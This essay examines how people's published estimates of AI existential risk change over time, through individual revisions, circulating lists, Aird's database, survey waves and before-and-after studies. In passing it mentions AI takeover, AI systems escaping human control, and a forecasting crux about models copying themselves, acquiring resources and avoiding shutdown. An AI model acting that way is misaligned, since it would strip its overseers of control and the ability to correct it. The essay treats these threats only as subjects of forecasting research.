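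Shah first told interviewers that AI systems had a 90% chance of being safe without additional intervention, as *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* reports. The remaining 10% risk assumed no help from people who work specifically to protect the long-term future, and with their help he put the risk at about 5%. He later reconsidered futures in which AI improves suddenly and added about four points. He also said the 5% was even more made up than the 10%, and that all his estimates were anchored on that first 10%.

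Christiano's concern about AI may not have risen between 2019 and 2023, even though his published numbers did. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* lists his 2023 estimates, which include 22% for AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying, and 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The 46% includes wars and permanent dystopias, whereas his 2019 estimate of 10% covered only misaligned AI and measured the loss in the future's expected value. If an AI takeover destroyed half of that value on average, a 22% chance of takeover would reduce it by 11%, which is close to the 2019 estimate. Christiano also warned in 2019 that he would give different numbers if asked again.

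The drop in Alexander's estimate from 33% to 20% is harder to explain. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he argues for his current view but doesn't explain the change. His 20% matches the chance he gives that the first AI systems beyond human control will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that AI permanently limits humanity's potential in some other way, for example under an abhorrent regime. Adding 30% of the remaining 80% would bring his estimate for existential catastrophe to 44%.

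The forum writer's method resembles Carlsmith's and uses 11 claims about why AI might not destroy humanity. In the first article, these claims produced a risk of 37.5%. The writer thought this was far too high and cut it to 3.38% to allow for bias and other factors, which divided the odds of catastrophe by about 17. Dividing the odds by about 3 instead would have produced the later estimate of 17.42%, even if the writer's view of all 11 claims hadn't changed. However, the writer reports changing the probabilities of some claims and mentions recent cases in which AI systems escaped human control.

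### How often a new threat model is the reason

None of the six changes in the table was attributed to a newly named threat model. Shah's revision is the closest, because it came from thinking about a particular kind of scenario, sudden improvement, but that scenario was already central to Bostrom's 2014 book. The revision still shows that a person can nearly double their estimate by thinking harder about a danger they have known about for years.

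Two of these people, Carlsmith and Alexander, wrote after both threat models of 2025 had been named. Carlsmith had led the Open Philanthropy team where much of the early thinking about AI-enabled coups took place, so he almost certainly knew of the idea, but he was more worried about misaligned AI. Alexander thought a company's leaders would struggle to carry out a coup in secret. He was more afraid of a coup by a government, but he thought even a successful coup would usually turn out fine, because a secure dictator in a rich world would have little reason to be brutal.

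Some people give political reasons for their estimates, though these don't always change the number. Alexander thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development. If a pause removed all the risk, his 20% risk estimate should fall to 12%. He left it at 20%, partly because a pause might only delay a catastrophe and partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in futures that were already safer. In *My AI vibes are shifting*, another forum writer cites the strength of governments and growing public dislike of AI among the reasons for seeing less risk.

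Carlsmith reasoned that the superforecasters' lower estimate should make him somewhat less worried, since a higher one would have made him more confident in his own view. But he changed his view only a little, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he had already allowed for thoughtful people disagreeing. He published no new estimate, so this change does not appear in his published numbers.

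Five people who happened to publish more than one estimate can't represent the field. But if new threat models regularly caused large changes in total risk estimates, at least one of the five would probably have mentioned such a case.

### The lists that circulate

Most people see these estimates in lists that give each person a single number. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, the lead author of the learned optimization paper, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed this alongside 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton's number was for extinction, but Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much milder than extinction.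 Axios gave no date or time span for Hinton's estimate, so readers cannot use it to measure later changes.

Repeating an estimate can introduce errors. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but then describes his estimate as the chance of destruction by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over a decade would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

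Estimates can also differ because forecasters make different assumptions about how much people will do to reduce the danger. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for all existential risks assumes that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce them. He has compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects us to remove, which implies an estimate of about 1 in 3 without that effort. Comparing one person's estimate with the effort to another's without it would exaggerate their disagreement.

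Fame affects whose estimates get listed. In a list Alexander made in 2023, everyone's estimate was 50% or lower except Eliezer Yudkowsky's, which was above 90%. Alexander warned that this was misleading, because he had trouble thinking of other very pessimistic people who were famous enough and had publicly given a number. Readers of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* were similarly concerned that published low estimates would anchor people while many researchers kept higher ones private. People with no settled estimate are even easier to leave out. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he did not know how worried to be.

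People who change their minds also get more attention than people who don't. Shapira, who hosts the interview show *Doom Debates*, invited the economist Noah Smith back because Smith's estimate had changed. A collection of public revisions will therefore make opinions look less stable than they are.

Rounding can hide changes in an estimate. Alexander thinks his true estimate is a few points above 20% if there is no pause, and a few points below it once he accounts for the possibility of one. He rounds both to 20% because people object to numbers as specific as 18%. He admits he may also be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low. A threat model that raised his private estimate from 18% to 21% would leave his public estimate at 20%.

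Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the practice of estimating P(doom) as making up a number. Carlsmith rightly defends it on the grounds that a rough number is easier to disagree with than a phrase such as "significant risk". An estimate doesn't have to be accurate to measure a change of mind, but the person has to mean the same thing by it each time, and it must not move much for no reason.

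### Aird's database

Michael Aird made a more careful collection in 2020. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, he wrote that people were still relying on the informal 2008 Oxford poll, which had probably influenced his own choice of career. According to a later review he cites, the poll had only 13 participants. He feared people would rely on Ord's numbers in the same way, and hoped that collecting many estimates would reduce the influence of any single one. He also offered a blank version so that people could write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's.

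For each estimate, Aird (2020) recorded who made it, when, exactly what it referred to and where it came from. He also noted whether he had properly read the source, which few lists do. His entry for the researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a 50%, 40% or 33% chance that humanity won't survive AI, all from one interview in 2014. Armstrong had said that his number fluctuated a lot, and it was unclear whether he meant extinction or something broader.

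The database still works better for comparing people than for following one person. Shah's entry shows 5% in the main column and his revision to 9% in the notes, so anyone who copied only the main column would have missed the revision. A separate row for each date would solve this. Aird also warned that the estimates were not independent, since many of these people knew each other and had seen each other's numbers. The live version's front page lists its last update as May 2023, before either of the 2025 threat models was named.

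Aird took many entries from a review of methods by Simon Beard and colleagues. That review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, found that researchers often repeat poorly made estimates even when better ones exist. Later lists have borrowed from Aird. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, for example, draws heavily on his database and warns that it may contain errors. An estimate's appearance in several lists is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

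### Stated reasons and real causes

When someone publicly revises their own estimate, the change can't come from a different mix of respondents, as it can in repeated cross-sectional surveys. Their explanation, which such surveys lack, may also reveal which argument or event they found important, though people don't always know why they changed their minds.

Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. A year later he put it above 10% but did not say how far above, so a change of mood could explain most of the rise or only a little. If he had read about a new danger on the day he revised his estimate, he might sincerely have named that danger as the reason when he was just in a gloomier mood. A new threat model could also make a person generally more uneasy, and months later they might wrongly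 credit the change to a new AI system because that is easier to point to.

Friends and colleagues also influence estimates. Carlsmith noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it, and that he could not fully correct for this. Gowers is unusually open about how he came to study the question. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, asked him to join the panel. If Gowers later publishes an estimate, he may well defend it with arguments about AI, but a colleague will have led him to those arguments.

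People may also choose which reasons to make public. A researcher at an AI company has to consider how an estimate will affect their employer, and critics can always suspect a motive. Hubinger gave his estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to go public, and some people called it a blunder while others called it marketing.

If people published a separate estimate for each route to catastrophe, it would be easier to check their reasons for changing their totals. If someone says they raised their total from 10% to 15% because of AI-enabled coups, their estimate for coups should have risen by about five points, unless they also changed their view of other routes. If it hardly moved, the explanation is probably wrong. None of the five people in the table has published a full set of such estimates at two dates.

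## Studies that measure beliefs before and after people hear arguments

When surveys are years apart, many things could have changed people's estimates in between. In a before-and-after study, the same people answer twice, minutes or weeks apart, and the researcher knows which arguments they heard and when. This design comes closest to observing how a threat model affects someone's estimate of the risk.

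In the studies so far, an hour of argument noticeably raised newcomers' estimates of the risk, while people who already knew the subject changed theirs little, even after weeks of argument. None of the studies tested a newly named threat model.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. The physics teacher Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

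About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They answered the question adapted from ESPAI by choosing one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In the second survey, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
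|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people who knew less gave estimates similar to those of people who knew more. By the end of the evening, those who had known less tended to give higher estimates than the others, so they were not catching up with the better-informed group.

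Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, both downwards. If each was as likely to move up as down, there was a one in four chance that both would move down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the idea that AI systems trained on human writing may understand human values unusually well. Experts had also probably heard Soares's case before, so the counterarguments would be the part most likely to be new to them.

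This audience was self-selected, and its starting median was ten times that of the AI researchers in ESPAI. People with no interest in the subject might react differently. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who took the first survey was 4.4 points rather than 6.4.

Some people may have given higher numbers because they felt pressure to agree with a speaker who had just spent an hour arguing for higher numbers. The poll was anonymous, which reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

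The ranges also distort individual changes. A move from 39% to 41% counts as a 20-point change, while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

Attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so a person who found the talk revealing might have decided that they had known only "a little" beforehand. If several people did this, that would explain part of the difference between newcomers and experts.

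### How much answers move anyway

The Harvard study had no control group to answer the same questions before and after a talk on something else. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives some idea of what such a group might have shown. In an informal poll, AI Impacts asked about 500 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one short argument, and then repeated the question. Ten of the arguments were about AI risk. The eleventh, a control, had the same introduction, but its conclusion was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

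After reading an argument, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. For the ten real arguments, AI Impacts reports an average rise of "about 1.3%", without specifying whether this means percentage points. The rise is small either way, compared with the starting mean of 24%. If the percentages cover all 500 people, about 100 went up and 75 went down. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fifteen.

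The argument about music raised estimates less often than most of the others, but two of the real arguments raised them even less often. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that it is a good argument that AI will affect music, so people could sincerely call it compelling without thinking it showed any danger.

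The least successful argument appealed to expert opinion and mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example. Readers suggested that people who had started above 5% moved towards that number. A paper on a new threat model could have the same effect if it included its authors' low estimate. Some people would then lower their estimate of the total risk, even if they found the new danger convincing.

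The most successful arguments concerned human activity getting out of control, through bad human goals, destructive tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI systems as hostile new agents ranked lower. Only about 45 people saw each argument, so the ranking could easily differ in another sample. If it holds, arguments about gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups, which also begin with human institutions, might persuade the public more easily than arguments about a rogue AI.

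Counterarguments had a much clearer effect. In an early round of 40 people, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later rounds, estimates rose overall. A reader proposed following each objection with a reply. The Harvard format was similar because Soares could answer Kestin's objections, which may be why estimates there still rose.

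The results also depended on how people entered their answers. People using a slider changed their estimates more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People choosing from buttons, which included one for less than 1%, gave lower starting estimates.

At Harvard, 39% of people changed their answers, close to the 35% in this poll, so some of the Harvard changes were probably noise too. But noise should move people up and down about equally often. In the poll, rises outnumbered falls by four to three, while at Harvard the ratio was nearly five to one, so something about the evening probably raised people's stated estimates. A third survey, answered at home a few weeks later, would have helped show whether the arguments had persuaded people or they had gone along with the people around them.

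Other experiments have measured concern or willingness to act instead of probability. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hoes and Gilardi in which accounts of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about AI's current harms. People can become more concerned about everything at once, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't all rise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children had the most potential. This result doesn't show that the existential risk message left people's estimates unchanged, because someone could think extinction quite likely and still see nothing useful to do about it.

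### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study that gave people much more time to think than a paragraph or a single evening allows. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It followed the 2022 tournament, where months of discussion had changed few minds.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of eleven people. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

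All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics began by reading essays that made the case for AI risk. Over eight weeks, sceptics and concerned participants argued in an online forum and held video calls every two weeks with someone from the other group. On each call they tried to summarise the other person's view, then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics could also question experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

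| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised theirs, four lowered theirs, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell.

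Small changes in belief are not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said their beliefs had changed, while 41% gave answers too complicated to count as yes or no.

### What moved the participants

Rosenberg and colleagues published each person's estimates and the reasons they gave. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk. One of them went from 60% to 30%, the largest fall in the project. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the eight-week project began, and many leading figures in AI signed a public statement on extinction risk as it was ending. These participants might have changed their estimates by the same amount from reading the news alone, and this project, too, had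 no control group to test that.

People answering the Harvard question were told to assume that AI companies would proceed unimpeded, which largely excluded this reason for optimism. The difference in questions could therefore partly explain why estimates rose at Harvard but fell here.

A few participants did respond to particular scenarios, which is the nearest these studies come to showing the effect of a threat model:

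- A concerned participant gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans survive, for example because the AI keeps them to trade with distant aliens. This person put 10% on such takeovers and lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55%.
- A sceptic began to worry about a dangerous period in which AI systems are gaining control over humans but are not yet clearly superior. Partly for this reason, the estimate rose from 0.4% to 1.1%.
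- Another sceptic thought that people might become unable to live without AI tools and so be less likely to regulate them. Together with uncertainty about AI progress, this raised the estimate from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The first of these participants shows that a grim new scenario can lower someone's estimate. This project did not count survival under AI rule as an existential catastrophe, so moving probability from extinction to that scenario reduced the total. ESPAI counts permanent disempowerment, so the same change of mind might have left the answer there at 65%.

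The third participant's worry resembles part of what a paper named "gradual disempowerment" nearly two years later. The worry barely affected the total, perhaps because it was about whether people would prevent a catastrophe that the sceptic already thought very unlikely.

Another sceptic started the project with an estimate of 3%. They raised their estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence to 4% after discussing the idea and learning that someone else's estimate was unexpectedly high. Later they decided that restrictions on open-source work might cause AI progress to stagnate, and lowered their overall estimate, finishing at 2%. A study that recorded only the first and last answers would have missed that an argument for higher risk had influenced this person.

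Several changes had little to do with learning about AI. One sceptic doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher. Another changed theirs after noticing that the definition of catastrophe covered more outcomes than they had thought.

One sceptic, who had started with an estimate of one in a hundred million, saw about a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that it must already be too low. The sceptic raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again without much reason. The reasoning for the first increase is sound, because a rational person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Likewise, someone who expects writers to name new threat models, and expects each to raise their estimate of the total risk, should raise it now. Their estimate then need not move much when a new threat model appears.

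### Why the two sides stayed apart

Each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary found that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

The sceptics and the concerned participants differed in which kinds of argument they trusted. The sceptics doubted theoretical arguments with many steps, but expected to respond if someone demonstrated a dangerous ability in a real AI system. One of the questions that mattered most to the forecasts was whether testers would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If testers did find this, the median sceptic expected to raise their estimate of the risk of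 AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.25%, and two sceptics expected to reach 5%. The median concerned participant expected to go from 22.9% to 30.5%.

People's predictions about their own minds could be wrong. If these are right, a paper that only describes a threat model will do little to persuade such sceptics, while one that reports an experiment, like the coin experiment on goal misgeneralization, may do more.

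### People who already know the concepts

It's much easier to compare people who know an idea with people who don't. Severin Field did this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts with a response rate of about 10%.

In the survey, 21% of respondents knew of instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and another 63% had at most heard of it. The abstract incorrectly gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

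Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was larger on whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, which concerns how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the others.

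Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But worry could also have led people to the research, or something else could cause both. For example, a person who enjoys speculating about the distant future might be more likely both to read this literature and to worry about AI.

The safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the correlation. They made up 9% of respondents and came mostly from a single fellowship programme. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, they averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they also rated their familiarity about two points higher than everyone else did, and answers had a typical spread, the difference between them and other respondents could by itself produce a correlation of nearly −0.2. Familiarity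 would then be almost unrelated to agreement among the other 91%.

When the same person answers twice, differences in profession, temperament or taste for speculation can't explain a change in their answers. In Field's survey, each expert rated nine statements about AI, read a randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI alignment. The fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

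Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the responses to the different passages were similar. The experts rated their agreement with statements, so the results can't be converted into changes in the probability of catastrophe. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Reading a passage for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity.

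Still, the other studies provide little evidence that familiarity alone makes people worry. Before the Harvard event, people who knew the arguments well gave similar estimates to people who knew them slightly. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics had a median of 80 hours to learn the case and remained sceptical.

### From a whole case to one new scenario

Soares presented a complete case for extinction, which could change a listener's view of every step from building advanced AI to losing control of it. A new threat model usually adds one route to catastrophe or strengthens one step in the argument. If a listener added a single new scenario to their estimate, as Ana added scenario C, they would have to give it a probability of about 13% to go from 50.5% to 56.9%. That is a high probability for a danger they have just heard of, so the rise at Harvard is probably a poor guide to how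 much one new paper would raise estimates.

The event also involved little awareness growth, because 88 of the 89 people had already heard at least a little about the arguments. Most of them were deciding how seriously to take a danger they knew about, which is closer to ordinary persuasion than to noticing a new possibility.

Newcomers' reactions are a poor guide to specialists' reactions. The Harvard experts' reactions don't show how specialists respond to new arguments either, because those experts had probably heard nearly everything in the talk before. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in 2025, could have contained something new even for people who had worked on AI risk for a decade. The adversarial collaboration has the best examples of well-informed people giving more weight to a particular scenario. In those few cases, some estimates of catastrophe rose and one fell.

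Nobody has shown how long such changes last. The second Harvard survey came right after the event, and Field's experts answered again right after reading. If a new threat model raised people's estimates for only a month, a before-and-after study could detect the rise, but an annual survey would probably miss it.

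## Can the records isolate the effect of a newly named threat model?

The records cannot isolate the effect of a newly named threat model. Before-and-after studies record exactly when people heard an argument, but nobody has run one on a threat model that was new at the time. Other surveys were taken before and after a threat model was named, but they did not record who had read about it, and much else happened between them. Calculations based on the records show that an effect as large as several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

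### What an answer requires

The effect of naming a threat model is the difference between what people estimate now and what the same people would estimate now if nobody had named it. No survey can record that second estimate. A survey that asks before and after the naming gives:

Observed change = effect of the naming + change that would have happened anyway

Suppose a researcher estimates the risk at 10% in 2022. She then reads a paper on goal misgeneralization and sees the release of ChatGPT, and in 2023 she estimates the risk at 14%. If ChatGPT alone would have raised her estimate to 13%, the paper added one point, but if ChatGPT alone would have raised it to 17%, the paper lowered it by three. Her two estimates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the paper raised or lowered her estimate.

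To separate the two parts of the change, a study needs:

- **A dated exposure:** the researcher knows when people met the idea, which may be long after its publication or before it.
- **A record of who was exposed:** otherwise the answers of people who never heard of the idea dilute those of people who did.
- **Unchanged questions:** the wording, definitions and answer format are the same both times.
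- **A comparison group:** similar people who did not meet the idea show what would have happened anyway.

| Record | When people met the idea | Who met it | Same question | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 to 2023 | Publication dates only | Rough measure of earlier thought | Yes | None |
| Panel of 2016 and 2019 | Publication dates only | Not known | Yes | None |
| LEAP | Publication dates only | Not known | No repeated answers on catastrophe yet | None |
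| Harvard event, 2026 | Known | Known | Yes | None |
| Poll of 500 Americans | Known | Known | Yes | Readers of the argument about music |
| Field's survey of AI experts | Known | Known | Yes | Readers of a news article |

Only the last two studies meet all four requirements, and both used arguments that had been public for years.

### Progress in AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, both between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI waves. According to Grace and colleagues, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 waves. It then moved by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 wave.

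Researchers' views of what would follow high-level machine intelligence hardly changed. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of its arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The year's progress seems to have changed researchers' timelines for very capable AI more than their expectations of its effects.

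This suggests that ChatGPT had little effect on answers to the extinction question without a deadline, but doesn't prove it, because opposing changes could have cancelled out. Some researchers may have raised their estimates because they expected less time for safety work, while others may have lowered theirs because they were impressed by how well a chatbot followed instructions. The version with a hundred-year limit should be more sensitive to earlier arrival dates, but AI Impacts only introduced it in 2023.

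AI progress also affects when people write about threat models. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-Enabled Coups* both concern AI systems that can replace workers, soldiers or officials, a prospect that looked much closer in 2025 than in 2019. If the same progress prompted the papers and worried survey respondents, risk estimates would rise around the time of publication even if no respondent had read either paper.

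### Publicity, policy and wording

Publicity can change estimates without adding any new danger. On 8 September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later the post had 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% followed the resignation, according to CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

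Two weeks after the resignation, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) described several routes to extinction for a general audience, including an engineered disease, a nuclear war and an AI that turns the Earth into paper clip factories. Specialists had discussed all of these for years, but some readers had probably not heard of several of them. A survey of the public that autumn might have measured the combined effect of several old threat models.

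These events will also make LEAP's first repeat of its catastrophe question harder to interpret. Its panelists first answered in May and June 2026, before Coxon resigned. If someone names a new threat model next year and estimates rise, the events of September could also explain the rise.

Policy events are even harder to allow for, because they can move estimates either way. Grace and colleagues mention that governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union had begun to consider regulating AI before the 2023 wave. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for an international framework that could deliberately slow AI development. This might lower a reader's estimate by suggesting that somebody will act in time, or raise it by suggesting that the people closest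 to the technology are frightened.

Changes in wording are easier to avoid, but those in the 2019 survey and the Harvard survey have already spoiled two comparisons.

### Ideas that spread before they have a name

A threat model may be named in a publication with a clear date, but people learn of the idea over many years. For example, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. The article also mentions a company founded to pursue the idea and a short discussion of it in a book by Stuart Russell. ESPAI has described a version of the argument to some of its respondents since 2016, so the survey itself has introduced people to it.

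When a threat model circulates before it is named, comparing surveys from before and after the naming understates its effect. Suppose learning of a threat model raises a person's estimate by 4 percentage points. If 30% of respondents know of it at the first survey and 50% at the second, the average rises by 0.8 points between surveys. But the second average is 2 points higher than it would be if nobody had thought of the idea, and 1.2 of those points were already present in the first survey.

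This problem affects goal misgeneralization in particular. The coin experiment was circulating before the 2022 ESPAI wave, so that wave's answers are not a clean baseline for the October 2022 paper.

People also learn of threat models second-hand. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), an overview that appeared eight months after *Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes the earlier paper's central claim that the risks could emerge from interactions between several social systems as each moves away from human control. A survey that measured exposure by whether people had read *Gradual Disempowerment* would wrongly count someone who had read only the overview as unexposed to the threat model.

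### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

The 2022 and 2023 ESPAI waves offer the cleanest comparison of estimates before and after a threat model was named, because the question was identical and the waves were little more than a year apart. The mean probability respondents gave to extinction or permanent disempowerment from future AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%.

Grace and colleagues received 149 answers to this question in 2022, with a standard deviation of 22.1 points, and 1,321 in 2023, with a standard deviation of 23. (The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their mean.) The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from sample to sample, is:

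√(22.1² / 149 + 23² / 1,321) ≈ 1.9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the observed rise, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4.

For the comparison to detect a real change four times out of five, the change would have to be about 5.4 points, a third of the starting mean. If everyone added the new scenario as Ana did, the average respondent would have to give it a probability of about 6.4% to produce such a rise.

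Most of the uncertainty comes from the small 2022 sample. Even with unlimited answers in 2023, the standard error would have been 1.8 points. Adding the question about losing control of AI, which went to different people, reduces the uncertainty somewhat. The mean answer to that question fell by 1.1 points, with a standard error of 2.3. Weighting the two changes by their precision gives an average fall of 0.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 3 points to a rise of just under 3.

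Few respondents are likely to have read any particular paper, which makes its effect even harder to detect. If a tenth of them read about a new threat model and raised their estimates by 5 points, the overall mean would rise by half a point, the same as the observed rise. Detecting a change that small four times out of five would take about 33,000 answers in each wave, but AI Impacts invited only 18,459 people in 2023.

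Larger samples would not separate the possible causes. Even if a survey established that researchers' estimates had not changed at all, the reason could be that nothing affected them, or that a frightening year of AI progress raised them by 3 percentage points and the prospect of regulation lowered them by 3.

### The threat models named in 2019

"What failure looks like" and the paper on learned optimization both appeared in the first half of 2019. The ESPAI median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. This does not show that the two publications left researchers' estimates unchanged, mainly because nobody recorded which respondents had read them. If hardly any had, the stable median is not evidence of how readers reacted.

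AI also advanced a great deal in the six years between the waves. Zhang and colleagues mention advances such as the language models BERT in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020. By the autumn of 2019, researchers already expected AI to write a bestselling novel 25 years sooner than they had in 2016. Researchers took Russell's argument more seriously in 2022 than in 2016, but this doesn't show that the two publications changed their views, because the advances in AI could explain the shift equally well.

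The small panel that answered in both 2016 and 2019 avoids some of these problems, because the people are the same and the time between surveys is shorter. Besides the pooled medians, Zhang and colleagues published one result for the panel alone. They converted each person's five probabilities for AI's long-run impact into a score, from 2 for certainty of an "extremely good" outcome to −2 for certainty of an "extremely bad" one. Among the 68 people who answered both times, the average score was 0.48 in 2016 and almost the same in 2019.

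This is the best evidence available on the 2019 threat models, but it is weak. The standard error of the change was 0.092, so the true average could have fallen by as much as 0.19. Each percentage point that a person moves from "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad" lowers the score by 0.02, so a fall that large would match an average shift of about 9 points. The score also would not change if the probabilities of "extremely good" and "extremely bad" rose equally.

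If ten of the 68 had read one of the two publications and moved 5 percentage points of probability from neutral to "extremely bad", the average score would have fallen by about 0.015, a sixth of the standard error. Even a larger fall could have had other causes. For example, a computer program beat leading professionals at poker in July 2019, a month after the paper on learned optimization appeared.

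AI safety researchers were much more likely than machine learning researchers to have read both publications. But nobody asked them for their risk estimates in both 2016 and 2022, so the changes in the two groups' estimates can't be compared.

### Gradual disempowerment

The records can't isolate the effect of *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, because nobody has yet measured a change in risk estimates. The estimates from 2023 and 2026 come from different people who answered different questions.

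The gap between ESPAI's mean of 16.2% in 2023 and the Harvard audience's starting mean of 50.5% in 2026, for example, is clearly not evidence of the paper's effect. LEAP's question about mass death mostly does not cover this threat model.

The ESPAI question suits this threat model much better, since it covers permanent and severe disempowerment. A new wave could therefore provide the missing measurement from after the threat model was named, and the 2024 wave is the closest one from before. If both waves had as many answers to the question as the 2023 wave, the standard error of the difference would be 0.9 points, and the comparison would detect a change of 2.5 points four times out of five.

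Even then, the change could not be attributed to *Gradual Disempowerment*. *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared only three months later, so no pair of ESPAI waves can separate their effects. The events of September 2026 would also fall between the waves. Many of the 2023 respondents already knew of a similar danger, so much of any effect could have occurred before the first measurement.

### Comparing people who have met the idea with people who have not

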